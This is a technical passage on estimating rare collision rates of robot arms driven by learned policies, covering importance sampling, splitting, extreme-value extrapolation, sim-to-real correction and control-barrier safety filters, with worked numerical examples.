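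Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, observe that a system usually has far fewer ways to fail than random inputs, so their proposals concentrate on a few directions in the input space. One of their two fitting methods, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly draws 10,000 samples, keeps the 20% that came closest to failure, and refits the proposal to them. In all five test set-ups, a proposal restricted in this way estimated the failure probability more accurately than unrestricted ones. The most realistic test was a diving F-16 with 202 random inputs. A π0-style policy that runs 40 inferences in an episode uses 64,000 random numbers, over 300 times as many.

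### How the estimate can be falsely low

Suppose the true collision rate is 1 in 10,000 episodes. Parts that stick out of the gripper cause 40% of the collisions, and a rare wrong route causes the other 60%. The tester knows only about the parts and builds a proposal that samples them more often. Under this proposal, the wrong route is rarer than normal, at one in a million episodes, so its weight is 60.

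The estimate is still correct on average, but a tester who runs one test will almost certainly report a rate less than half the true one and believe it to be precise. In more than 99.9% of tests with 900 episodes, the wrong route never occurs, and the estimate is about 0.4 in 10,000 with a small standard error. In the remaining tests, the wrong route occurs once and the estimate is about 7%.

Checking that the average weight over all episodes is close to 1 is common but doesn't help in this example. A much lower average suggests that the proposal leaves out part of normal operation, but here the missing part makes up only 0.6 in 10,000 of normal operation, so the average would be 0.99994.

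Adaptive methods can create the same problem on their own. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) describe how a method that keeps recentring a single proposal on the best sample so far can settle on one kind of failure and neglect the others. They use several proposals at once to keep the samples diverse.

### Defensive mixtures

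A defensive mixture takes some episodes from the dangerous proposal S and the rest from normal operation P:

Q = α S + (1 − α) P

Since Q is never smaller than (1 − α)P, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α = 0.5. With the ideal proposal above, this mixture needs about 1,900 episodes instead of 900, which is an acceptable increase.

The tester has to choose between S and P once, at the start of each episode, use that choice throughout, and compute the weight from the mixture density of the complete episode. If the tester chooses again at every step, the cap applies only to each step's weight, and the product of many capped weights can still be very large.

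Schmerling tested a mixture proposal on a simulated aeroplane that follows a planned path between obstacles and has a 0.4% probability of collision. The method gave each likely way of colliding its own component. Normal operation can be added as a further component to cover unforeseen collisions. Fewer than 500 samples gave a usable estimate within two seconds, whereas an estimate from 500 plain samples would have had a relative error of about 70%. However, the program could calculate the likely collision points from the aeroplane's known equations of motion, and a VLA has no comparable equations.

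A defensive mixture limits how much an unknown kind of collision can distort the estimate, but it doesn't make one easier to find. In the example with the wrong route, half of the 1,900 episodes are ordinary, and the chance that the wrong route appears among them is about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the collisions the proposal overlooks have a combined probability below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 ordinary episodes without a collision, the same number as on the real arm. Because only half the episodes are ordinary, the tester must run about 60,000 in total, which is practical because it takes a little over a day at Kim's pace. A limit of one in a million would take nearly four months on the same computer.

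Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn a weighted estimate into an upper confidence bound. They want to certify a set of starting conditions, so the randomness lies in where the system starts. With W = 1/(1 − α) as the largest weight, V as the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and β as the permitted chance of error, the bound is

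p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

The last term allows for what the samples may have missed. Even with no collisions, getting this term below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence with α = 0.5 takes about 172,000 episodes, nearly six times as many as the plain clean test.

The bound performs better when failures are more common. In simulations of a small drone that had to stay within a band of heights, the true failure rate was about 1.37%. A million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the usual method for unweighted counts. The program's outline of the dangerous starting region missed some failures, but the ordinary part of the mixture made up for that. A second simulation, of a car braking behind another, had a true failure rate of 0.85%. The gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the unweighted bound.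 Both failure rates are more than 80 times the operator's limit, and neither system used a learned policy.

### Searching for collisions

A good proposal has to sample collisions often, so building one requires finding some collisions first. Falsification searches for any conditions under which a system violates its specification. Adaptive stress testing, as Kim describes it, uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. A program chooses the disturbances step by step and receives a higher reward for failures that result from likely disturbances.

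Neither search yields a probability. Suppose one finds that the arm hits the post when a part lies rotated by 14° and the light is dim. The risk depends on how many similar scenes end in a collision and how often they occur, and we can't estimate either from one example. Even a thousand such examples can't be averaged into a rate, because the search picked each one based on earlier results and there are no known weights to correct for that. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, since it may have missed scenes where the arm collides.

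*StressDream* (2026) is an example for robot manipulation. It uses a video world model, which predicts what the cameras will show after given actions, and steers the predictions toward bad outcomes. It also predicted failures for some recorded motions that had succeeded. According to the paper, these are not necessarily false alarms, because a motion can succeed by luck when the cameras miss something important. The predictions are useful for choosing what to test next, but the share of predicted failures is not the robot's actual failure rate.

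ROBOGATE maps where a controller starts to fail. Kim varied eight properties of a simulated pick-and-place task, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles. The first stage spread 20,000 episodes evenly over the possible values, half with a Franka Panda arm and half with a UR5e. Kim then ran 10,000 more episodes with the Panda, using a simple rule to target the region where the success rate was between 30% and 70%, but only 31% of them fell in that region. A statistical model fitted to the Panda results ranked a random failure as riskier than a random success 78% of the time, up from 75% without the second stage.

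The resulting boundary marks a 50% chance of success. For a 0.1 kg object, it lies at a friction coefficient of about 0.43, and heavier objects need more friction. For the arm at the post, the boundary that matters is where the collision probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which may lie elsewhere. About 10% of the Panda's episodes over both stages ended in a collision, but this is the rate for the conditions Kim chose to sample. Kim doesn't reweight it for a particular factory, but an operator who knew the factory's mix of friction, mass and other properties could, because the sampling plan is known.

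Kim also ran seven learned policies on 68 industrial scenes in the same simulator, and none completed any of the scenes. One policy, SmolVLA, collided in 66 of them. Another, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of episodes in a different simulator, so results can change drastically even between two simulators.

Searching for failures works best before estimating their rate. Dietrich and colleagues first explore the starting conditions to map the region where failures occur, then use that region as the dangerous part of a defensive mixture. The same order would suit the arm. An evaluator could collect collisions with any search method, build a proposal component around each kind, add a component for normal operation, and then estimate the collision rate from fresh episodes.

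### Weighted tests on a walking robot and an arm

He and colleagues used their failure-predicting network to measure failure rates as well as to train policies. Their most relevant result comes from simulations of the Go2, a four-legged robot. At each step, the simulator can place one of 10,000 bumps or dips near the robot. The network scores all of them, and if any score is high enough, the program picks riskier ones more often but still draws uniformly 1% of the time. The weight of an episode is the product of its step weights. The program stops favouring riskier choices when that product becomes too small, which in the study's simulated arm tasks means below 0.01.

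The original walking policy failed in an estimated 3.58 of every 10,000 episodes, based on 119,990 weighted episodes. The same number of plain simulation episodes would have produced about 43 failures. The weighted episodes included at least 681, which is the number of episodes where the original policy failed and the improved one succeeded. More failures don't guarantee a proportionally better estimate, since their weights vary. The improved policy's failure rate was 1.47 in 10,000. Both rates are close to the operator's limit, but they include falls, getting stuck and running out of time as well as hard knocks to the body or thighs.

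One weakness is that the same network guided training, switched between the two policies, and selected the terrain for evaluation. If it rates some dangerous terrain as safe, that terrain gets little coverage in both training and evaluation. Running a few hundred thousand simulated episodes without using the network to choose the terrain would provide an independent check.

There are few tests of importance sampling on physical arms. He and colleagues ran one with π0.5 on an AgileX Piper, a small arm that had to put a banana on a plate. They drew risky layouts more often than harmless ones, ran 50 trials, and estimated a failure rate of 11.2% for the original policy, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. They also report the effective sample size, a measure of how uneven the weights are:

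effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size was 12.4 out of 50 trials, but the weighting probably saved effort, since an interval of the same width would take roughly 140 ordinary trials. The effective sample size doesn't distinguish failures from successes, which add nothing to the estimated failure rate whatever their weight. The interval may still be too narrow, because He and colleagues computed it by repeatedly resampling the 50 trials, and resampling can't account for a failure with a large weight that never occurred.

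For the combination of the original and the retrained policy, the estimate was 3.7%, with an interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. This estimate came from the recorded trials of the two policies, without separate trials of the combination. All of these figures are rates of task failure, and even 3.7% is 370 times the limit at the post. The test shows that weighted trials are practical on an arm, but it does not show that they work for rare collisions.

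### Splitting

Splitting avoids weights. It breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones, and for collisions the natural measure of progress is clearance. An arm that touches the post must first have come within 20 mm of it and then within 10 mm, so

p = P(within 20 mm) × P(within 10 mm, given within 20 mm) × P(contact, given within 10 mm)

If each of the three probabilities is 5%, the collision rate is 0.05³, or 1.25 in 10,000. A tester can measure a probability of 5% with a modest number of episodes:

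1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary episodes and record the smallest clearance in each. About 50 come within 20 mm.
2. Use those 50 as starting points for 1,000 new episodes that also come within 20 mm, and count how many come within 10 mm.
3. Use the episodes that came within 10 mm in the same way, and count the contacts.
4. Multiply the three shares.

If the episodes at each level were independent, the relative error of the product would be about 24% after these 3,000 episodes. Plain simulation would most likely produce no collisions in 3,000 episodes. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 17,000 episodes with splitting and 800,000 with plain simulation. In practice, splitting saves fewer episodes than this because new episodes resemble the ones they came from.

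The simplest way to make new episodes is to save the simulator's state when the arm crosses the 20 mm line and continue from there many times with fresh random numbers. This works poorly with action chunks. At 0.5 m/s toward the post, the arm covers the last 20 mm in 40 milliseconds, while one chunk may last half a second. The policy draws no new noise in that time, so the new episodes would be nearly identical.

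Subset simulation, the version that Helal and Elvira describe, can change the random inputs of the whole episode instead. For each Gaussian number ε, the program can draw a fresh Gaussian number η and compute

ε′ = √(1 − c²) ε + c η

where c is between 0 and 1 and sets the size of the change. This formula preserves the bell curve. The program then reruns the episode, keeps the new version if the arm still comes within 20 mm, and otherwise keeps the old one. Scene properties can change in a similar way, so the method also works for a deterministic policy. Helal and Elvira also describe how to choose the levels during the run, by setting each one so that a fixed share of the present episodes passes it.

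Subset simulation can also overlook collisions. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, note that when a system can fail in several ways, the chains of modified episodes can get trapped in one region, which makes the estimate inaccurate. They address this by choosing the intermediate levels so that samples are kept in several directions. But a method can only preserve directions that appear in the first level. If the wrong route occurs in 1 of 5,000 episodes, a first level of 1,000 episodes will miss it about 82% of the time, and small changes to ordinary episodes may never lead to it.

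Splitting is practical only in a simulator, because nobody can rerun an episode on a physical arm with the same glare, grip and gear friction and change only the policy's noise.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses on the real arm are much easier to collect than collisions. Extreme-value theory uses the most extreme values in a data set to estimate the probability of values beyond them. Meteorologists and hydrologists used it long before road-safety researchers did. In *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018) trace its use in road safety to Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), who estimated crashes at intersections from how narrowly vehicles missed each other, so researchers no longer had to wait for enough accidents.

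For the arm, the data are the smallest clearances in each episode. The tester chooses a threshold u, such as 15 mm, and counts any episode with a smaller clearance as a near miss. The excess y is the distance by which a near miss goes past the threshold, so a clearance of 12 mm has an excess of 3 mm, and contact means an excess of 15 mm. The tester then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses:

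P(excess > y) = (1 + ξ y/a)^(−1/ξ)

Here a sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/a). A negative ξ means that the excess has an upper limit, and a positive ξ means a heavy tail. The Gaussian distribution corresponds to ξ = 0 and the Student t with 4 degrees of freedom to ξ = 0.25. The estimated collision rate is

p = (share of near misses) × (1 + ξ u/a)^(−1/ξ)

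*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem behind the fit and uses it to train policies. If values are independent and come from one distribution, the distribution of their excesses over a threshold approaches the fitted form as the threshold becomes more extreme. The theorem holds for most common distributions, so the tester doesn't have to assume the values are Gaussian.

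Suppose 100 of 2,000 episodes are near misses, with an average excess of 2.4 mm. The table shows the estimated collision rate for five values of ξ, each with the same average excess.

| Shape ξ | Scale a | Estimated collisions per 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.88 mm | 0 |
| −0.1 | 2.64 mm | 0.1 |
| 0 | 2.40 mm | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 mm | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.92 mm | 4.5 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so a best fit of zero is compatible with every row. The same 2,000 episodes could be consistent with collisions being impossible or with a collision rate more than four times the arm's limit. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 2,500 near misses, or 50,000 episodes, which is more than the clean test needs. Extrapolation works better as an early warning. If a few thousand episodes suggest a rate of 1 in 500, the operator can stop testing and fix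 the arm.

The traffic study *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) warns that threshold fits are highly sensitive to the chosen threshold and that closely spaced readings usually need declustering, which means keeping only one value from each cluster. It therefore fits a related distribution to the most extreme value in each block of time. Using one clearance per episode avoids clustering within an episode, but a knocked tray can still cause related near misses across episodes.

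Extrapolation also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. Cavadas and colleagues put this as the process being smooth enough to extend to levels nobody has observed. Their study is one of the few that compare the extrapolated estimate with actual collisions. In a driving simulator, a hundred people completed 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres, nine of which ended in a head-on collision. Cavadas and colleagues fitted their models to the time left before a head-on collision, using only manoeuvres with less than 1.5 seconds to spare and leaving out the collisions themselves. The two best models predicted collision rates of 1.95% and 1.98% for such close manoeuvres, and the observed rate was 1.91%.

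That agreement is encouraging, but it rests on only nine collisions. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.7% to 3.1%, so a prediction half as large would also have been consistent with the data. For rear-end collisions, the models predicted a rate of about 0.33% and the observed rate was 0.40%, based on only two collisions. The researchers had also chosen how to rescale the rear-end data partly by which method predicted better. Neither comparison is much evidence that the models could accurately predict a rate of 1 in 10,000.

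Newer work has better data but still covers only road traffic. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews studies that extract near misses from drones, street cameras and the sensors of self-driving cars, including one that estimated crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Comparable tests on robot arms are hard to find. An operator could run one by placing the soft dummy post described earlier close enough to the arm to produce dozens of contacts, fitting a model to the near misses alone, and comparing the predicted share of contacts with the observed share.

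Suitable clearance data for arms exist. Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, recorded the smallest clearance in each episode for a simulated arm whose motions a second program corrected to stay at least 15 mm from obstacles. The closest approach was 16.7 mm, and they did not extrapolate. A fit to such data would be misleading because the correction cuts off the tail just above 15 mm. The fitted distribution would probably end there and give a collision rate of zero. Any remaining collisions would come from failures of the correction, for example when an obstacle is missing from its map, and the recorded clearances do not include such failures.

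### Collisions without near misses

A policy that occasionally takes a wrong route through the post causes the same difficulty. Suppose the arm normally passes the post at 40 mm with little scatter, but goes straight into it once in 5,000 episodes. The clearances from 2,000 episodes will probably all be near 40 mm, and extrapolating from them will give a collision rate close to zero. The true rate is 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. No episodes have clearances of 20 or 10 mm that would reveal the risk, because the wrong route is a separate path rather than a larger deviation from the normal one.

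The operator can estimate the two parts of the risk separately, extrapolating from near misses for scatter around the normal route and counting episodes for wrong routes. The rule of 3/n applies again to the second estimate, which therefore needs about 30,000 episodes.

When wrong routes come from the policy's own noise, the operator can replace some of those episodes with tests that don't move the arm. The operator can save the camera images and joint readings from just before the arm reaches the post, run the policy on them repeatedly with fresh noise, and check each planned path against the position of the post. Cowling's arm waited about 0.17 seconds for each chunk from π0.5, so 30,000 draws would take about an hour and a half. The draws should cover many recorded episodes, since repeated draws from a few images reveal little about other scenes. The check covers one inference at a time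 and assumes that the arm follows its targets exactly, so it can miss collisions that build up over several chunks or come from a part slipping in the gripper. If the check finds a path through the post, the noise that produced it is a good starting point for an importance-sampling proposal.

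## Carrying a simulated estimate over to the physical robot

If the operator simulates a million episodes and counts 32 collisions, the simulated arm's collision rate is about 0.3 in 10,000, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. But the arm in the factory differs from the simulated one in many small ways, and simulating more episodes won't reduce those differences.

| What differs | Example at the post |
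|---|---|
| Contact geometry | The simulated part is 2 mm thicker than the real one, so the simulator reports too many collisions |
| Camera images | Real glare hides the edge of the post, but simulated light doesn't |
| Delay | The simulator leaves out 20 ms of delay, which costs 2 mm if the arm is moving toward the post at 0.1 m/s |
| Friction | The part slips further in the real gripper |
| Obstacle position | The post stands 2 mm closer to the arm than in the simulator |

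Errors of a few millimetres matter most when the arm passes close to the obstacle. If the scatter is Gaussian with σ = 5 mm and the clearance is 20 mm, a real post 2 mm closer than the simulated one raises the collision risk from 0.3 to 1.6 in 10,000, which is over the limit. At 40 mm of clearance, the 2 mm makes no practical difference because the risk from scatter is negligible either way.

Differences in the images are harder to express in millimetres. In MetaFine, a fine-manipulation benchmark from *Beyond Binary Success* (not the paper on sequential tests with the same main title), severe changes in lighting reduced the best policy's success rate at grasping a specified part of an object from 80% to 15%. Two other policies switched a toggle in 85% and 79% of normal trials, but under severe lighting changes one succeeded in 83% and the other in 11%. A simulator with the wrong lighting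 could therefore give a nearly correct estimate for one policy and a badly wrong one for another.

Some newer simulators are video world models, like the one in *StressDream*. *Physical Canvas* (2026) tests the reliability of its model, which also predicts touch, by comparing success rates in the model with those on the real robot. This comparison is sensible for common outcomes, but the two success rates can agree to within a percentage point while the collision rates differ a hundredfold. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that earlier video world models let the robot's pose drift and lost fine detail over long predictions. Near the post, a drift of a few millimetres would invalidate the estimate.

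### The worst-case shift

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A collision is one such event, so

real collision rate ≤ simulated collision rate + total variation distance

This bound holds for any policy and any kind of mismatch, but it is rarely useful for small rates. If the distance is 1%, a simulated rate of 0.3 in 10,000 only shows that the real rate is at most 100.3 in 10,000.

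A small physical error can also produce a large total variation distance. For example, two Gaussian clearance distributions with σ = 5 mm and means 2 mm apart have a total variation distance of 16%. Their collision rates differ by only 1.3 in 10,000, so the bound is over a thousand times larger than the actual difference. To get the distance below 1 in 10,000, the means would have to agree to within about a thousandth of a millimetre.

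One could instead compare only whether each episode ends in a collision. The distance then equals the difference between the simulated and real collision rates, which makes the bound as tight as possible. But measuring that difference requires knowing the real collision rate, which the operator is trying to estimate.

### Adding an allowance to the simulated bound

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, first assume that the simulator is exactly right. They treat it as a random number generator, count failures in n independent episodes and compute the Clopper-Pearson bound on the failure rate. If the real failure rate may exceed the simulated one by up to α, they add α to the bound.

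They also calculate how much confidence the uncorrected bound loses. Suppose the simulated arm collides in 1 of 20,000 episodes and the real arm in 1 of 10,000. Their formula gives the probability that a nominal 95% bound, computed from simulation alone, is at least as high as the real rate:

| Simulated episodes | Actual confidence |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 78% |
| 100,000 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0% |

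Running more simulations makes the bound less reliable here, because the bound tightens around the wrong collision rate. Vincent and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a bound's precision and its robustness, and recommend adding an allowance rather than using a less precise bound.

They tested the corrected bound on a simulated four-legged robot by varying how random its starting position was. The bound held with its stated confidence whenever the actual shift was within the allowance. However, the robot standing in for the real one was also simulated, and the smallest allowance above zero was 5 percentage points, 500 times the operator's limit. The theory doesn't give a value for α, and they acknowledge that choosing one may be difficult.

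### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Another approach is to measure the simulator's error on the robot. For a scene X, let Y be the real outcome and f the simulated one, both between 0 and 1. The average real outcome can be split into two parts:

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

The first part needs only simulation, so it is cheap to estimate. The second is the simulator's average error, which a tester can estimate by running the same scenes in both places. With N simulated scenes and n separate paired scenes, the estimate is

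μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

This is called prediction-powered inference, and statisticians have also used it to combine a computer's guesses about many galaxies with a few human classifications. The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, provided all scenes come from the operating distribution. Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

The first term becomes negligible with enough simulation. The method then gives a more precise estimate than n real trials alone only if the differences vary less than the real outcomes do.

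Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply this to robot arms under the name SureSim. Their main version pools all n + N scenes. A scene with only a simulated result contributes f, and a paired scene contributes f + (Y − f)(n + N)/n, so the pairs make up for the scenes without a real trial. The program then builds a confidence interval by a kind of betting:

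1. Give every candidate value m for the true average one unit of imaginary money.
2. Before looking at the next contribution Z, use the earlier ones to choose a stake λ, positive to bet that Z will be above m and negative to bet that it will be below.
3. Multiply the money by 1 + λ(Z − m).
4. Rule out m if its money ever reaches 20, for 95% confidence.

If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and money that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The interval consists of the values of m for which the money has not reached 20. Unlike many textbook intervals, it is valid for small samples and doesn't assume a bell curve.

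Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and scored both partial and full success. Each analysis used 60 paired trials and 90% confidence. For a diffusion policy trained only to pick up a tomato, adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The table shows this experiment and two with a fine-tuned π0.

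| Policy and test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The last row most closely resembles the arm at the post. The policy's average score was 98%, and the simulator couldn't predict which few trials would go badly. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so simulation didn't help.

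Stochastic policies make pairing harder, because the same scene can end differently on a second attempt. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in simulation and on the robot, and averaged the results of 20 simulated runs that started within a 2 cm square around each real starting position. Averaging gives a steadier prediction of success, but 2 cm is as large as the clearance at the post. They also tuned the simulated lighting to maximize the policy's success rate. The paired trials correct for any bias this adds to the average, but an operator who relies on the simulator to predict collisions should match the lighting to real images instead.

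### Why pairing can't certify a rare event

Suppose the operator runs 50 paired episodes and every pair agrees. By the formula for a clean test, the probability of disagreement in a new scene could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. If only the real arm collides in every scene where the two disagree, the real collision rate could be 5.8 percentage points above the simulated one, a gap 580 times the operator's limit.

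Lowering the bound on disagreement between simulated and real outcomes to 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 pairs of episodes that all agree. If none of those episodes included a collision, the real episodes alone would have been enough for the arm to pass the ordinary collision-free test.

Some methods would hide this problem because they base the margin of error on the measured spread of the differences. If all 50 differences are zero, that margin is also zero, and the estimate would be the simulated rate with no apparent uncertainty. SureSim's interval avoids this by allowing for differences that the sample may have missed.

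Even with many pairs, the simulator has to predict which scenes end in a collision. Suppose the real and simulated arms each collide in 1 of 10,000 episodes, but independently of each other. They then disagree in about 2 of 10,000 scenes, and the differences have twice the variance of the real outcomes. The estimator above is better than real trials alone only if more than half of the real collisions also occur in the simulator in the same scenes. This is hard to achieve with a stochastic policy, because a slightly different image can lead to a different motion even when the random numbers are the same.

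### Tests that can stop at any time

The betting method also lets an operator check the result after every episode without weakening the guarantee. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, use simulators only to choose the stakes. Their program keeps a bank of simulators, each with its own prediction of the average outcome and its variance, and gives more weight to those that predicted earlier real outcomes well. Before each real trial, it computes the weighted average m and variance v, then sets the stake against each candidate value μ:

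λ = κ (m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²)

Here κ ≤ 1 controls how aggressive the bets are. Only real outcomes change the bettor's money, so the interval is valid even if every simulator is wrong, though bad simulators make it wider. The earlier *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) gave a single estimate without an interval.

The follow-up, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026), compares the intervals with those from nine other methods, on artificial data and on real robots. The betting intervals were 52% narrower on average, and 32% narrower with at most 30 trials. The real tests included a humanoid following speed commands and recorded trials of a mobile arm lining up with a hole. For the recorded trials, the "simulators" were mathematical distributions unrelated to the robot, so those gains came from choosing good stakes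 rather than from accurate physics.

The gain disappears when collisions are rare. If a collision counts as 1 and a clean episode as 0, the largest permitted bet for a candidate rate μ multiplies the money by 1/(1 − μ) on each clean episode. After n clean episodes the money is at most 1/(1 − μ)ⁿ, which reaches 20 only when (1 − μ)ⁿ falls to 0.05. The ordinary clean test has the same condition, so even a perfect simulator can't reduce the 29,956 episodes needed.

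Betting the maximum is also risky, because one collision wipes out all the money. With half the maximum stake, the arm needs about 59,900 clean episodes, but a collision only halves the money and adds about 13,900 episodes to the test. Half the maximum is the best stake if the true rate is half the limit, so a simulator's prediction of such a rate is useful for choosing the stake. In this case, the formula above would give almost the maximum stake if κ were 1, so the operator would have to set κ to about 0.5.

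### Comparing clearances

Paired trials are much more informative about clearance, because every pass gives a distance even if nothing touches. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, studied a similar measurement for self-driving cars, the closest distance to another vehicle. They use a control variate, which subtracts a multiple of the simulated result to cancel some of the chance variation in the real one. With the best multiple, n pairs and k further simulations, the variance of the estimated average is

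(1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. At intersections, the correlation was above 0.9, and 138 pairs with 781 further simulations gave as precise an average as 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by less than 1%.

Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages and doesn't cover the tail of the distribution. Badithela and colleagues found in simulated tests that the method's intervals can contain the true value less often than they should. A later version, in *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), replaces exact pairs with a network that predicts real results from other data. It reduced the variance by up to 38% in tests on driving and real manipulation, but it still needs real trials from the operating distribution to correct the network's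 errors.

Suppose the differences between real and simulated clearance at the post have a standard deviation of 3 mm. The average difference over 50 pairs would then have a standard error of 0.4 mm, small enough to detect a post that stands 2 mm too close. Fifty collision-free episodes would almost certainly not reveal that misplacement.

### A procedure for working near obstacles

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure a simulator's error on hardware, add it to the simulation as a disturbance and test the controller again. They start the robot and the model from the same state, give both the same command and record how far apart they end up. If Λ is the largest error in N independent comparisons, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ the error in a new comparison exceeds Λ with probability at most ε. For ε = 1%,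 95% confidence requires 299 comparisons. Controllers that passed the second simulated test also worked on small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot without further tuning.

Two changes would make Akella and colleagues' method more suitable for the arm. They compare single time steps, but a 1% chance of a larger error at each of 25 steps could add up to as much as 25% over a pass, so the operator should compare whole passes. They also draw a new disturbance at every step, which lets errors partly cancel. The error in a misplaced post's position should instead stay constant within an episode. The size of the error can also depend on where the arm is and what it is doing. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the error separately for each state and command, which would avoid applying the error from a fast turn to a slow pass.

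The operator could proceed as follows:

1. **Calibrate.** Measure the post, the cameras, the delay and the gripper's friction, adjust the simulator to match, and then freeze it. Trials used for tuning can't also serve as the test.
2. **Compare.** Run about 300 production scenes on the arm, with the soft dummy post, and in the simulator. Record the smallest clearance in each pass and compare the averages, the spreads, the lowest values and the routes.
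3. **Inflate.** Move the simulated post toward the arm by the upper confidence bound on the average shift, and widen the simulated errors to the upper bound on the real spread.
4. **Recompute.** Estimate the collision rate again, with importance sampling if it is low.

Suppose the simulator gives an average smallest clearance of 20 mm with σ = 5 mm. In 300 pairs, the real arm passes 1 mm closer on average with the same spread, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3 mm. The 95% upper bounds are about 1.3 mm for the shift and 5.4 mm for σ. With these bounds, and if clearances are Gaussian, the estimated collision rate rises from 0.3 to about 2.4 in 10,000, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000. Increasing the average simulated clearance to about 21.2 mm would bring the rate back to the limit. Because the result relies on two 95% bounds, it has only 90% confidence even if the Gaussian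 assumption is right.

The 300 pairs take five hours at 60 episodes an hour and mainly test the centre of the distribution. Even if no pair shows an unexpected route, such routes could still occur in 1% of episodes, which is 100 times the limit. If the real arm takes an unexpected route that the simulator can't reproduce, widening the simulated errors won't account for it, and the operator has to find the cause before using the simulated rate.

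## Safety filters and warning systems, and the collisions that remain

If a robot arm collides too often, its operator can retrain the policy or add a layer between the policy and the motors. A safety filter checks every command and changes those that would lead toward a collision. A warning system leaves the commands alone, but stops the arm or calls a person when a failure looks likely. Both can cut the collision rate sharply. The remaining risk depends on what the layer can detect, which parts of the robot it covers and how quickly the arm responds.

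### How a filter corrects a command

Most filters for VLAs use a control barrier function (CBF), a function h that is positive while the robot is safe. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from an obstacle h may fall quickly, but at h = 0 it may not fall at all. AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues tested on SafeLIBERO, works as follows:

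1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image and names the one obstacle most likely to be in the way.
2. An object detector draws a box around that obstacle, and depth readings from two cameras turn the boxed region into a cloud of 3D points. The program discards the farthest 20% of the points as outliers and keeps the largest cluster.
3. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper, and h is the distance between the two.
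4. At every control step, the program finds the action u closest to the policy's action that satisfies the limit on ḣ. This is a small optimisation problem that takes about 0.4 milliseconds.
5. The robot executes u. If the policy's action already satisfies the limit, u is the same action.

AEGIS uses α(h) = 10h, with time in seconds. Suppose the arm heads straight for the post and the policy keeps commanding 0.5 m/s. The filter allows an approach speed of at most 10h:

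| Clearance h | Fastest approach allowed | Speed the arm executes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 50 mm | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 20 mm | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 5 mm | 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

The filter starts to act at a clearance of 50 mm. The clearance then shrinks to 18 mm after 0.1 seconds and 2.5 mm after 0.3 seconds, but in theory it never reaches zero. An arm that passes the post sideways at a steady 20 mm keeps h constant, so the filter does not intervene at any speed.

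In this example, the arm must brake at 10 × 0.5 = 5 m/s² at 50 mm. If the arm can brake at only 2 m/s², the operator has to lower α(h) to 4h, and the filter then starts slowing the arm at 125 mm.

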